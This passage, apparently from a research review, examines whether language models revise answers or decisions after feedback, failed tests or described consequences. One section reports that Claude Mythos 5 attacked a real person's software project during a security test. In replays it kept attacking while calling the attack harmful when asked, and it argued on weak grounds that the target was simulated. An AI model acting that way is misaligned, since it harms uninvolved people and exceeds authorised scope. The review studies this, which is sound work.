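where p is the chance that an independent attempt succeeds, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each attempt succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. Suppose that p is 10%. Five independent attempts then succeed 41% of the time. If feedback raises the chance to 30% from the second attempt on, Seq@5 is 78%. If the model keeps resubmitting its first answer, Seq@5 is only 10%, so feedback can also do worse than independent attempts.

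The largest difference in the cost comparison was on a set of 28 domain-reasoning tasks, where a model has to satisfy a long list of requirements at once. With five independent attempts, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored highest, at about 14%. Feedback raised Opus 4.7's score from 7% with independent attempts to 50%, or from 2 tasks to 14.

The criticism came from another instance of Opus 4.7 that could see the grading criteria. Yen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by counting how many of the requirements that five models failed at first were met in their best later attempt:

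| Help between attempts | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| None (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Notice of failure | 34.4% |
| Criticism without access to the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Criticism with access to the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Criticism that left out the grading criteria was therefore no better than trying again. The criteria were the useful part, and a model could not always have worked them out. In one task, a strength coach for women had to turn down a man's request for a training plan...

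and had to name the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused all five times but cited his netball team instead, so every attempt failed.

In programming, a stronger model could use even a bare notice of failure. On 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a set of short Python tasks, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Five independent attempts | Told only that the program failed | Shown failed tests |
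|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Three of these models looked about equally good on independent attempts but differed widely once they received feedback. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark (excluding programming), the gain from more independent attempts barely correlated with the gain from feedback (−0.08). That estimate is imprecise, partly because 11 of the combinations showed no gain from more independent attempts.

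Some revisions failed because the model changed nothing. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Yen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions from several benchmarks. It judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some and 22% none.

A revision can address all of the feedback and still fail because it breaks something that worked before. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems while meeting 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed four of them, and its fourth failed only the requirement about flagging generalisations about groups. The fifth attempt fixed that but also proposed rewrites for material the model was supposed to leave alone, so it failed a requirement the fourth had met.

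### When the feedback is complete

A model might fail to improve because the feedback is vague or wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled this out by using tasks that a simple program can check, such as writing a text with an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. The models could revise up to eight times.

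Average success across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Size predicted success poorly among the smaller models, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not explain such gaps. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same Qwen-written drafts to meet an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%.

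Jiang and colleagues also gave models a fixed draft and asked them to add or remove different numbers of words. Some models changed the length by too little, and others cut too much. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for every request from removing 10 words to adding 20.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. To test whether the conversation history caused this, the researchers deleted everything except the task, the current draft and its feedback from runs that had begun to repeat. On the exact-length task, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42.2 percentage points more likely to produce something new in the next revision, but raised its final success rate by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the increases were 49.2 and 5.0 points. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse. Anchoring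 on earlier drafts is only part of the problem, because a model that writes something new still has to get the length right.

An earlier study, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can use nearly complete feedback on harder problems. GPT-4.1 mini commented on wrong answers with access to the right answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the comments. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had up to ten attempts per problem, and all of them levelled off below the scores the researchers estimated they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points short.

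The content of the comments still helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with these comments, 26.7 points more than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, its score rose from about 86% with the bare notice to 96.5% with the comments. If the questions had the usual four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt without knowing any science. The researchers noticed that on multiple-choice tests, models often stuck to one or two options even after being told repeatedly that they were wrong. Raising the temperature and telling models to avoid their earlier wrong answers helped, but the models still did not correct all their errors.

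### Criticism from users

Users rarely provide a full list of errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took OpenAI o3's answers to difficult questions and had a model insert one error into each. In one example, the error removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the answers with or without simulated user feedback about the error.

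Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. For the smaller Qwen3 8B, the rates were 42.7% and 77.9%. The larger model could find most of the errors itself, so feedback helped it less.

With feedback from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This is weaker evidence because a model judged whether each revision addressed the user's request, which put revisions written without seeing that request at a disadvantage. The judge also agreed only weakly with human annotators.

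The method of scoring can also hide an improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed an inserted error only when given feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the revision made with or without feedback was better. It chose the revision that fixed the error in only 54.6% of cases. Researchers who relied on such preferences could wrongly conclude that the feedback was useless.

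### Why the results differ

Feedback may help most when it supplies something the model lacks and can use, which would explain these findings. Gemini 3 Flash already found most of the inserted errors, so feedback added little. Llama 3.2 1B could not solve the grid puzzles even with good advice. Llama 3.1 8B could not solve many of the olympiad problems alone but could follow a better mathematician's comments. A larger model may therefore benefit more or less than a smaller one, depending on the task.

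The kind of information matters for the same reason. A failed test shows that a program is wrong on a certain input, but the model still has to work out why. The small code models in Verma's and İşcan's experiments were apparently bad at this, so test results gave them at best a modest advantage over a placebo. Sonnet 4.6 improved when told only that it had failed. A diagnosis leaves the model less to work out, which is probably why the file-pattern bug was fixed every time with a diagnosis but not with an error report.

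Sonnet's results also count against the idea that first-attempt accuracy determines how much a model's performance drops when its failures are in the prompt. Sonnet solved only 35.8% of the HumanEval Pro problems in five independent attempts, so most of the earlier programs in its prompt were bad. Yet it did much better with those programs and a notice that they had failed than without them. The ability to find what is wrong with a program probably matters more than how good the program was.

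Whether a model could in principle find the missing information itself depends on the task. It can find a bug by reasoning carefully, or discover that a text is 12 words too long by counting. Neither method reveals a grader's unstated preference, so on the domain-reasoning tasks even strong models needed a critic that had access to the criteria.

### Did the feedback give away the answer?

If a model does better with feedback than with the same number of independent attempts, something in the longer context made right answers more likely. This doesn't show that the model found its own mistake, because the feedback may have contained the correction.

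In an extreme case from Yen and colleagues, the tests called a function named "any_account_below_zero", but the problem never mentioned that name. The failure report revealed it, and Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed. Independent attempts could have succeeded only by guessing the name. The researchers found 15 such problems among 100 and excluded them from the coding comparisons. (Qwen3 Coder Flash received the same report, noted the mismatch in its explanation and still kept the old name.)

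Failed tests also reveal expected results, and a model could write a program that just returns them. Yen and colleagues told the models not to do this, but scored them with the same tests that produced the feedback. İşcan's hidden tests provide a better check. With facts from the tests, small models produced a program that passed the visible tests in 35 cases, and in 26 of those the program also passed the hidden tests. With blind resampling, the numbers were 42 and 26. If the facts had mainly encouraged programs that fit only the visible tests, more of the 35 should have failed the hidden ones. Verma's feedback also came from the scoring tests, but any advantage from this would have helped the condition that lost.

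Written comments can reveal the method without stating the answer. Masking the final number in comments on AIME problems leaves the intermediate steps in place. Cupiał and colleagues had a language model look for leaks in the teachers' comments on two of their tasks, and it found them in no more than 5% of the comments. But in their example of a successful exchange on a grid puzzle, the teacher told the student exactly how to rotate the shape in each of the four positions, so the student only had to apply the rule. The teachers did not have the answers in the main experiment. When the researchers gave the teachers the answers to the language puzzles, the students' final accuracy rose from 19.5% to 46.3% in tests with four Gemma models.

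This matters for deciding whether the model corrected itself, though not to a user who just wants a working program. The most informative result comes from Sonnet 4.6, which improved after being told only that its program had failed. It beat five independent attempts by 26 points on HumanEval Pro and by 17 on a similar set of problems. The model had to find the new program itself, although it did not have to detect the failure.

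Even this result has another possible explanation. A model that makes independent attempts may write nearly the same program every time, while one that can see its failed programs can avoid repeating them without understanding what was wrong. If a problem is ambiguous, trying the other interpretation may be enough. Researchers could test this by showing the model its earlier program, without mentioning any failure, and asking for a different solution. If that worked as well as telling the model that its program had failed, the improvement would come from trying something different and not from finding the error.

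## Revising a decision after its consequences are described

A failed test usually means that a program has a fault. A bad outcome is weaker evidence against a decision, because sound decisions sometimes turn out badly.

Researchers have described consequences to models in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester wants to know how the accident with bleach and vinegar affects a model's advice. The tester can mention the accident in the opening question, but the model then has no decision to revise, so a cautious answer shows only that mentioning the accident changed the probabilities of the model's answers. The tester can also report the accident after the model gives advice, in which case different advice is a revision. To test learning, the tester has to ask about a related mixture in a new conversation that leaves out the accident.

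If q is the question, a is the model's first decision and o is the reported outcome, the tests measure different probabilities:

outcome in the question: p(decision | q, o)

outcome reported after a decision: p(new decision | q, a, o)

later decision without the report: p(decision | q′),

where q′ is the related question. The accident is missing from the last of these, so it can affect a later decision only through further training or a saved note.

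### Outcomes in the question

In an early experiment, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) included the outcomes in the question. Their paper, *Right vs. Right*, tested 20 models on 1,730 ethical dilemmas written by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each dilemma sets two respectable values against each other. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife and can either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

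The researchers first asked each model to choose an action, then gave it the same dilemma with bad outcomes attached to the action it had chosen and good outcomes attached to the other. GPT-4o switched in 5.6% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT-3.5 switched in 9% to 10%, Mistral 7B in 21.0% and Qwen2 7B in 31.9%.

These figures compare answers to two prompts. The models were not told that their own choices had led to anything, so no model revised a decision. Some of the switches may not be responses to the outcomes. When Yuan and colleagues swapped only the order of the two actions, Qwen2 72B changed 3.7% of its choices and Llama 3 70B changed 8.3%. For Llama, adding the outcomes had hardly more effect than swapping the order of the actions.

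Yuan and colleagues infer that larger and more advanced models lean towards deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the outcome. But a model can also keep its choice because it started with a large margin, since, as with changes of wording, a shift in log-odds that overturns a small margin can leave a large one in place. If larger models start with larger margins, they will appear more deontological even if they give the outcomes as much weight as smaller models do.

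The differences between kinds of dilemma fit this explanation. The models chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time, the community over the individual 72% of the time and mercy over justice 68% of the time. For most models, adding outcomes had the least effect on the dilemmas about truth and the most on those about justice and mercy, which is what one would expect if stronger preferences are harder to overturn. (It would also fit models that treat honesty as a duty and mercy as something more flexible.)

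A model that chose only by outcomes might also keep its choice, because it had already taken them into account. For example, it is predictable that revealing an affair can end a marriage. Larger models presumably predict more of these outcomes, so the added text gives them less new information. A preference for the community over the individual, or for long-term over short-term benefits, which the models showed 84% of the time, is also not obviously a preference for duty.

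A better test would vary how bad the outcomes are. If a model kept the same choice as the harm rose from an awkward dinner to a death, duty would be a more plausible explanation. Yuan and colleagues varied whether the outcomes were good or bad, but did not systematically vary their severity.

### Money or electric shocks

In a 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people could keep money or spend it to reduce another person's electric shocks. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, turned this into a text-based task for 11 models. In the simplest format, the model read about the situation and answered once. In other formats, it was told how its spending affected the strength of the shock and decided repeatedly how much to spend. The last format also described the other person's hand movements, on an 11-level scale.

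The table shows how much money the models kept on average, in pounds. (Centaur is a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.)

| Model | One decision | Repeated decisions, reaction not described | Repeated decisions, reaction described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.00 | 10.00 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 10.00 | 3.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 9.40 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.00 | 8.97 | 6.10 |
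| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 14.03 | 12.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.00 | 13.37 | 14.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 10.26 | 9.69 |
| Centaur 70B | 0.00 | 2.97 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.00 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.36 | 7.31 | 4.86 |

Describing the other person's reaction significantly reduced the money kept by Qwen2.5 14B, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-V3. These four models account for about 90% of the drop in the average. The other seven did not change significantly, though Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen-Max were already keeping the minimum.

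The larger jump, from £0.36 to £7.31, may have little to do with morals. The published averages and spreads are what we would see if, across ten runs per model, Llama 3.1 8B kept all £20 twice and the models kept nothing in every other run. The single question therefore apparently produced all-or-nothing answers, whereas the repeated question asked for an amount, so a model can choose the middle simply because that option exists. Without the descriptions of the reaction, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o kept exactly £10 in every run.

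People showed the opposite pattern. Among the repeated formats, they kept the least money in the plainest one and more as the situation became more real, while the models kept the least when they read about the other person's reaction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to surface cues about harm. The comparison is loose, because the people had faced real money and a real person rather than a text. (The paper's introduction also gives the human result the other way round.)

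None of the formats can show whether the models responded to what they had done or to words about pain. The format with descriptions differs from the one before it in the text about the other person's reaction, so a model that became more generous after reading about anyone's pain would produce the same numbers as a model that connected the pain with its own spending. The repeated formats already stated how spending related to the shocks, so the descriptions probably made the harm more vivid without adding much information about it.

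A suitable control would show the model the same hand movements but say that another player's decisions caused them. If the model still gave up as much money, its own effect on the other person would not be the reason. Comparing the first decision with later ones could also help. The model has seen no reaction before its first decision, so any difference between the formats at that point must come from the instructions. After that, a model that responds to its own effect should raise its spending more after a violent movement than after a slight one.

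### Bad luck and good luck

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey described it in people in 1988. A model with outcome bias might advise against baking soda because a user slipped while scrubbing the tiles with it. It might also judge bad advice about bleach to be safe because a user followed it and wasn't harmed.

A proper test has to pair both good and bad decisions with both good and bad outcomes. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 recent models this way, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each of the 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, could be done with either of two tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

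One failure should barely affect the choice between the two tools. If the better tool has succeeded in 264 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 88.0% to 87.7%, which is still much higher than a rival's 60%.

Nakayashiki scripted an earlier run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned the run a success or a failure. A model read this run and wrote a lesson for future use, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model was then given the log and result of the earlier run, along with either the lesson or an irrelevant note, and had to choose a tool for the next run.

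| Earlier run | Chose the worse tool next, with an irrelevant note | Chose the worse tool next, with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed by chance | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| Worse tool, succeeded by luck | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The failure alone had almost no effect on the model's next choice. The failure did affect that choice when the model also read a lesson it had written about the failure, even though the lesson added no observations to those in the log and the report. The lesson alone was not enough either, since the model chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases when it read the same lesson after a reported success.

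A lucky success did not have a similar effect. Models almost always abandoned the worse tool after it had worked, so they were not simply repeating whatever had worked last time. But the log made the better tool easy to identify, and a lucky success might be more persuasive without such a record.

Switching tools after a failure can be reasonable rather than outcome bias, because the failure may mean that the tool has broken and will fail again. If q is the probability of a lasting fault, the better tool's chance of success on the next run is (1 − q) × 0.88. This falls below the rival's 0.60 only when q is more than about 32%, which is high for a tool listed in the prompt as working that day. In half of the tasks, the log also included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 in the others. Some of the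 18.1-point effect may be caution about a lasting fault, but the 4.2-point effect is clearly a mistake.

After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases when given the lesson it had written, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus 5.5 wrote that a failure was expected about once in eight runs and that a single one did not show that the choice had been wrong.

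The instructions for writing lessons contributed to the problem. After a failure, ReasoningBank has the model write concrete recovery procedures, which encourages it to recommend a change even when none is needed. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% with a single instruction for both successes and failures that also allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. Neither revision helped Mistral Large 4 much.

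This experiment does not quite test a later decision made without the report in view, because the model in the new session still saw the earlier result and a note about it. The earlier decision was also scripted, so the model was not judging its own choice. The results show that saved notes can carry the effect of an outcome into a new conversation, and that the effect can be harmful.

Seeing many outcomes gives a model better evidence than seeing one, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, had models choose repeatedly between options with different rewards. The models could use earlier rewards in the context to make better choices, but they tended to value each reward relative to the alternatives. In an invented example, an option that paid £6 next to one that paid £10 might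 seem worse than an option that paid £4 next to one that paid £1. Adding explicit comparisons between outcomes to the prompt improved choices among the familiar sets of options but worsened choices among new sets. A model that improves on the original problem has therefore not necessarily drawn the right conclusion from the consequences.

### Recognising harm and continuing

In the experiments with money and tools, a model could have misunderstood what was at stake. A security test run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 raised a different problem. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project belonging to a real person with no connection to the test. In October, the institute reported the results of replaying the episode with simulated tools.

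For the replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation. When asked, with about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when allowed to continue, its attack rate did not fall, and it continued in every run even with all 16 additions.

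The replays tested whether a description of likely harm would stop an action the model was about to take. The model had not yet read about any harm from its attack, so this was not a revision after an outcome. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they called an attack harmful when asked. But this gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

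One possible reason is that the harm often did not come up while the model was working. The model's reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. A direct question about the harm puts it into the context, and the model then answers from what it knows. Similarly, some models knew where Hillary Clinton was born but did not use that fact to retract a wrong answer about her.

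This cannot be the whole explanation, since some runs did mention harm. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the target was simulated, and its arguments were frequently bad. For example, it took a file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, whereas random mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

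An explicit instruction had more effect than the facts. The model attacked in every run without such an instruction, but in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack. In September 2026, Anthropic reported something similar in separate incidents. Clearer signs that a system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

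In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack immediately after concluding that its target was real after all. It may have stopped by chance, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. Reruns can also show that a bad action was not a fluke. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident at the institute, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

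All the institute's replays were simulations, and a model that suspects this may see no harm in continuing. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it suspected a simulation too often. Suspicion can also make a model look better. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the runs they analysed, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing it.

### What changes when a decision changes

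A model's judgement of an action, its expectations about what will happen and its choice can change separately. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures the difference between judgement and choice by presenting the same situations in two ways. In one situation, a hospital administrator called Dana can record an average waiting time of 38 minutes, which is true, or 29 minutes, which is false but would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo 3 7B consistently chose the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it chose the false figure in 20 of 32 runs.

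In the scenarios that passed a screening of its choices, OLMo 3 chose about one time in five to take the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson replaced the bonus and the threat to the jobs with mundane details, so the change of viewpoint was not the only cause. Post-training also mattered, since Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had the same kind of gap between judgment and action, but Tülu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model, had none that the test could detect.

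The comparison favoured judgement because the models could reason before judging but had to choose an action with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let the two models that showed a gap between judgement and action reason about the stakes before acting, they took the action they had judged wrong less often. But reasoning still moved OLMo 3 towards following a written rule in scenarios where doing so would hurt someone who was not present, so it did not simply make the models more concerned about harm.

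Together with the replays, this suggests that some models respond more to what they are permitted to do than to what will happen. This evidence supports Yuan and colleagues' conclusion about duty better than their own experiment does. It is still far from proof, since a model can follow a rule simply because training rewarded it for following instructions.

Models' choices can also contradict their expectations when no moral question is involved. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely certain future events were, then had them bet on those events at market prices. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and a bet that pays £1 if it happens costs 60p. By the model's own estimate, that bet is worth 70p, while the opposite bet costs 40p and is worth 30p. The models often chose the bet that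 was worth less than it cost by their own estimates. None bet in line with its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

The market price is evidence, so a model might reasonably move its estimate towards the price and bet less, but that would not normally be a reason to change sides. The models' bets were inconsistent with their stated beliefs, but they were not random, since each model mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed how it should value gains and losses.

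In another test, Pal and colleagues gave the models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then supplied the remaining measurements and asked again. All the models except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less accurately with the extra information. So even when a report changes a model's prediction, the new prediction may be less accurate.

Reasoning can change an action without a more accurate picture of the situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its hidden states, and the value it placed on each position from its moves. They then split the expected cost of a move into two parts:

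expected cost = cost of not taking the best move given the beliefs + cost of uncertainty.

The total fell from 0.681 before reasoning to 0.582 afterwards. The part measuring disagreement between the moves and the estimated beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the part measuring uncertainty in those beliefs rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

These numbers depend on rough estimates. The classifier that read the model's position from its hidden states was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so the model's beliefs may only have become harder to read. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted 29.2% of the moves, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The first term may therefore have been high partly because the estimates were poor.

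In the same maze, the model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and changes in its reported beliefs did not consistently explain these switches. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning text from a different decision, the model's move followed that text. Likewise, a model could change its action after a report of harm because of the text it happens to write about the report, without correcting its belief about what the action causes.

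A model's choice can differ from its judgement without being a mistake. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, whereas the models usually chose to allocate it at random and said it was unfair to decide by past behaviour. Reasoning first brought the models' judgements of responsibility closer to people's but, if anything, made them more likely to allocate the kidney at random. They may have been applying the principle that responsibility should not determine who gets treatment, which many doctors would agree with.

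## Whether prediction rules out self-correction

Some people would say that none of these experiments was necessary, because a text predictor cannot correct itself even in principle. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. The model's output depends only on its weights and its context.
3. The weights do not change during a conversation.
4. So a changed answer reflects a changed input and never a corrected mistake.

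A broader form of this view is common in public debate. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* criticises the Atlantic writer Tyler Austin Harper for claiming that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all".

The conclusion combines two claims. The first, that the input must have changed, follows from the steps about weights and context, unless the answer changed because of random sampling. The second, that the change in the answer was not a correction, also requires assuming that a change caused by new input cannot be a correction. Nothing in the first three steps supports that assumption.

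### What good prediction requires

Predicting text can be very hard. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of an interview in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the answer accurately, a model would have to work out what the professor knows about physics and how it applies to the question.

Corrections are part of the text that models learn to predict. Suppose a document contains "17 × 24 = 398. No, that should be". The next number is 408, and a model can give it a high probability only if it can somehow do the multiplication, because knowing which numbers are common in English won't help much.

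These examples show what very good prediction would require, but they don't show that any particular model can do it. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting writers' mistakes. In a weak pupil's homework, for example, the best prediction may be the wrong answer. Pretraining could therefore make a model able to correct an error without making it likely to do so, which would fit Tsui's finding that models often corrected their own errors only after someone added "Wait".

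Current models have also had post-training, which rewards answers for being correct or for pleasing people. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that this changes what a model is for. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer started redesigning it for children. They contrast this with WD-40, which was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have changed the basic formula to suit its other uses, so on this account it is still a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh because developers adjust them for their new uses.

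This is partly a dispute about what to call a model, and a new function doesn't guarantee that the model performs it well. Their other argument is more useful here. If one model is good at baseball questions and another at baking advice, next-token prediction can't explain the difference, because both models do it. It can't explain differences in correction either. Qwen3 Coder Flash often resubmitted a failed program unchanged and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, yet both produce one token at a time.

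### The training task and the result

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the process that shaped a system is different from what the system does. He says the objection that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still predicts tokens confuses the two. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either, and a monk can use such a brain to decide on celibacy.

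Alexander's other example is an actual next-token prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a spiral in six dimensions, and compares it with the expected line length by, in effect, rotating the spiral. It would be hard to guess this procedure from the training task.

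The comparison with evolution shows that a training task does not by itself limit what a system can do. But evolution also produced animals that cannot do algebra, so the comparison does not show that a model has any particular ability.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for describing a system in simple terms, such as "it only predicts tokens", and concluding from that alone that it cannot have some more impressive ability. By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings. They add that such an argument can work if there is evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability.

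Baldelli and colleagues' proof that a model needs a private record to play Hangman reliably is an argument of this better kind. No such proof is available for self-correction in general. The wrong answer, unlike Hangman's secret word, is in the transcript, and the model can often work out from the question what is wrong with it.

### Detecting an error without having beliefs

Murray Shanahan, who helped devise the twenty-questions example, wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts sequences. People often cite him in support of the argument from prediction, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he rejects the conclusion that such systems are "just" predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. His original point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate.

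In Shanahan's example, a person can look inside a pot to check whether it is full of water and change what they say. A simple chatbot cannot check, so Shanahan would not say without qualification that it has beliefs about the pot. The word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains images, web searches, the ability to run programs and eventually a body, because it can then find things out and act differently as a result.

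This is a good reason to be careful with sentences like "the model realised it was wrong", but it doesn't rule out that a model can detect an error, since a smoke alarm detects smoke without believing anything. A programming system that runs its own code, reads the error message and fixes the faulty line is also fairly close to Shanahan's example of someone looking into the pot.

### Two programs with fixed rules

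The steps about weights and context are true, apart from random sampling, but they are also true of simple programs that clearly do find mistakes. Take the logical formula from the discussion of checking:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Two hypothetical programs each receive a proposed setting of the variables and a message from the user. The checking program evaluates every bracket. If one is false, it tries changing the variables in that bracket until the whole formula is true. The compliant program ignores the formula and changes B whenever the user objects.

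| Proposed setting | User's message | Checking program | Compliant program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true (wrong) | None | Changes B, now right | Keeps it, still wrong |
| All true (wrong) | "That's wrong" | Changes B, now right | Changes B, now right |
| A and C true, B false (right) | "That's wrong" | Keeps it, still right | Changes B, now wrong |

Each program's output depends only on its input and its unchanging code, yet one program corrects mistakes and the other doesn't. Knowing that a system's output depends on its input is therefore not enough to tell whether it corrects mistakes. We also need to know what procedure it runs on that input. A user who saw only the exchange in the middle row could not tell the two programs apart, because their outputs there are identical. Placebos and false feedback help to identify the procedure because they add cases like the other two rows.

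A language model can behave like either program. On logic puzzles, the models Stav and colleagues tested mostly behaved like the checking program. Qwen2.5 7B behaved more like the compliant one when Tran merely objected to its trivia answers.

### Signs of error detection inside the network

A more specific objection to the idea that a model can find its own mistakes is that it picks an answer because the answer scores well, so judging the answer by the same score will tend to confirm it. The model needs some other source of information to conclude that the answer it picked is wrong.

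Earlier work by Kumaran and colleagues found that models store an internal evaluation of an answer just after giving it. This evaluation drives the confidence they state and can differ from the answer's probability. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that the same evaluation helps to detect errors. It also predicts which errors the model can correct, which none of the measures based on the model's behaviour could do. The paper hypothesises that reasoning models have learned to act on this evaluation when they backtrack.

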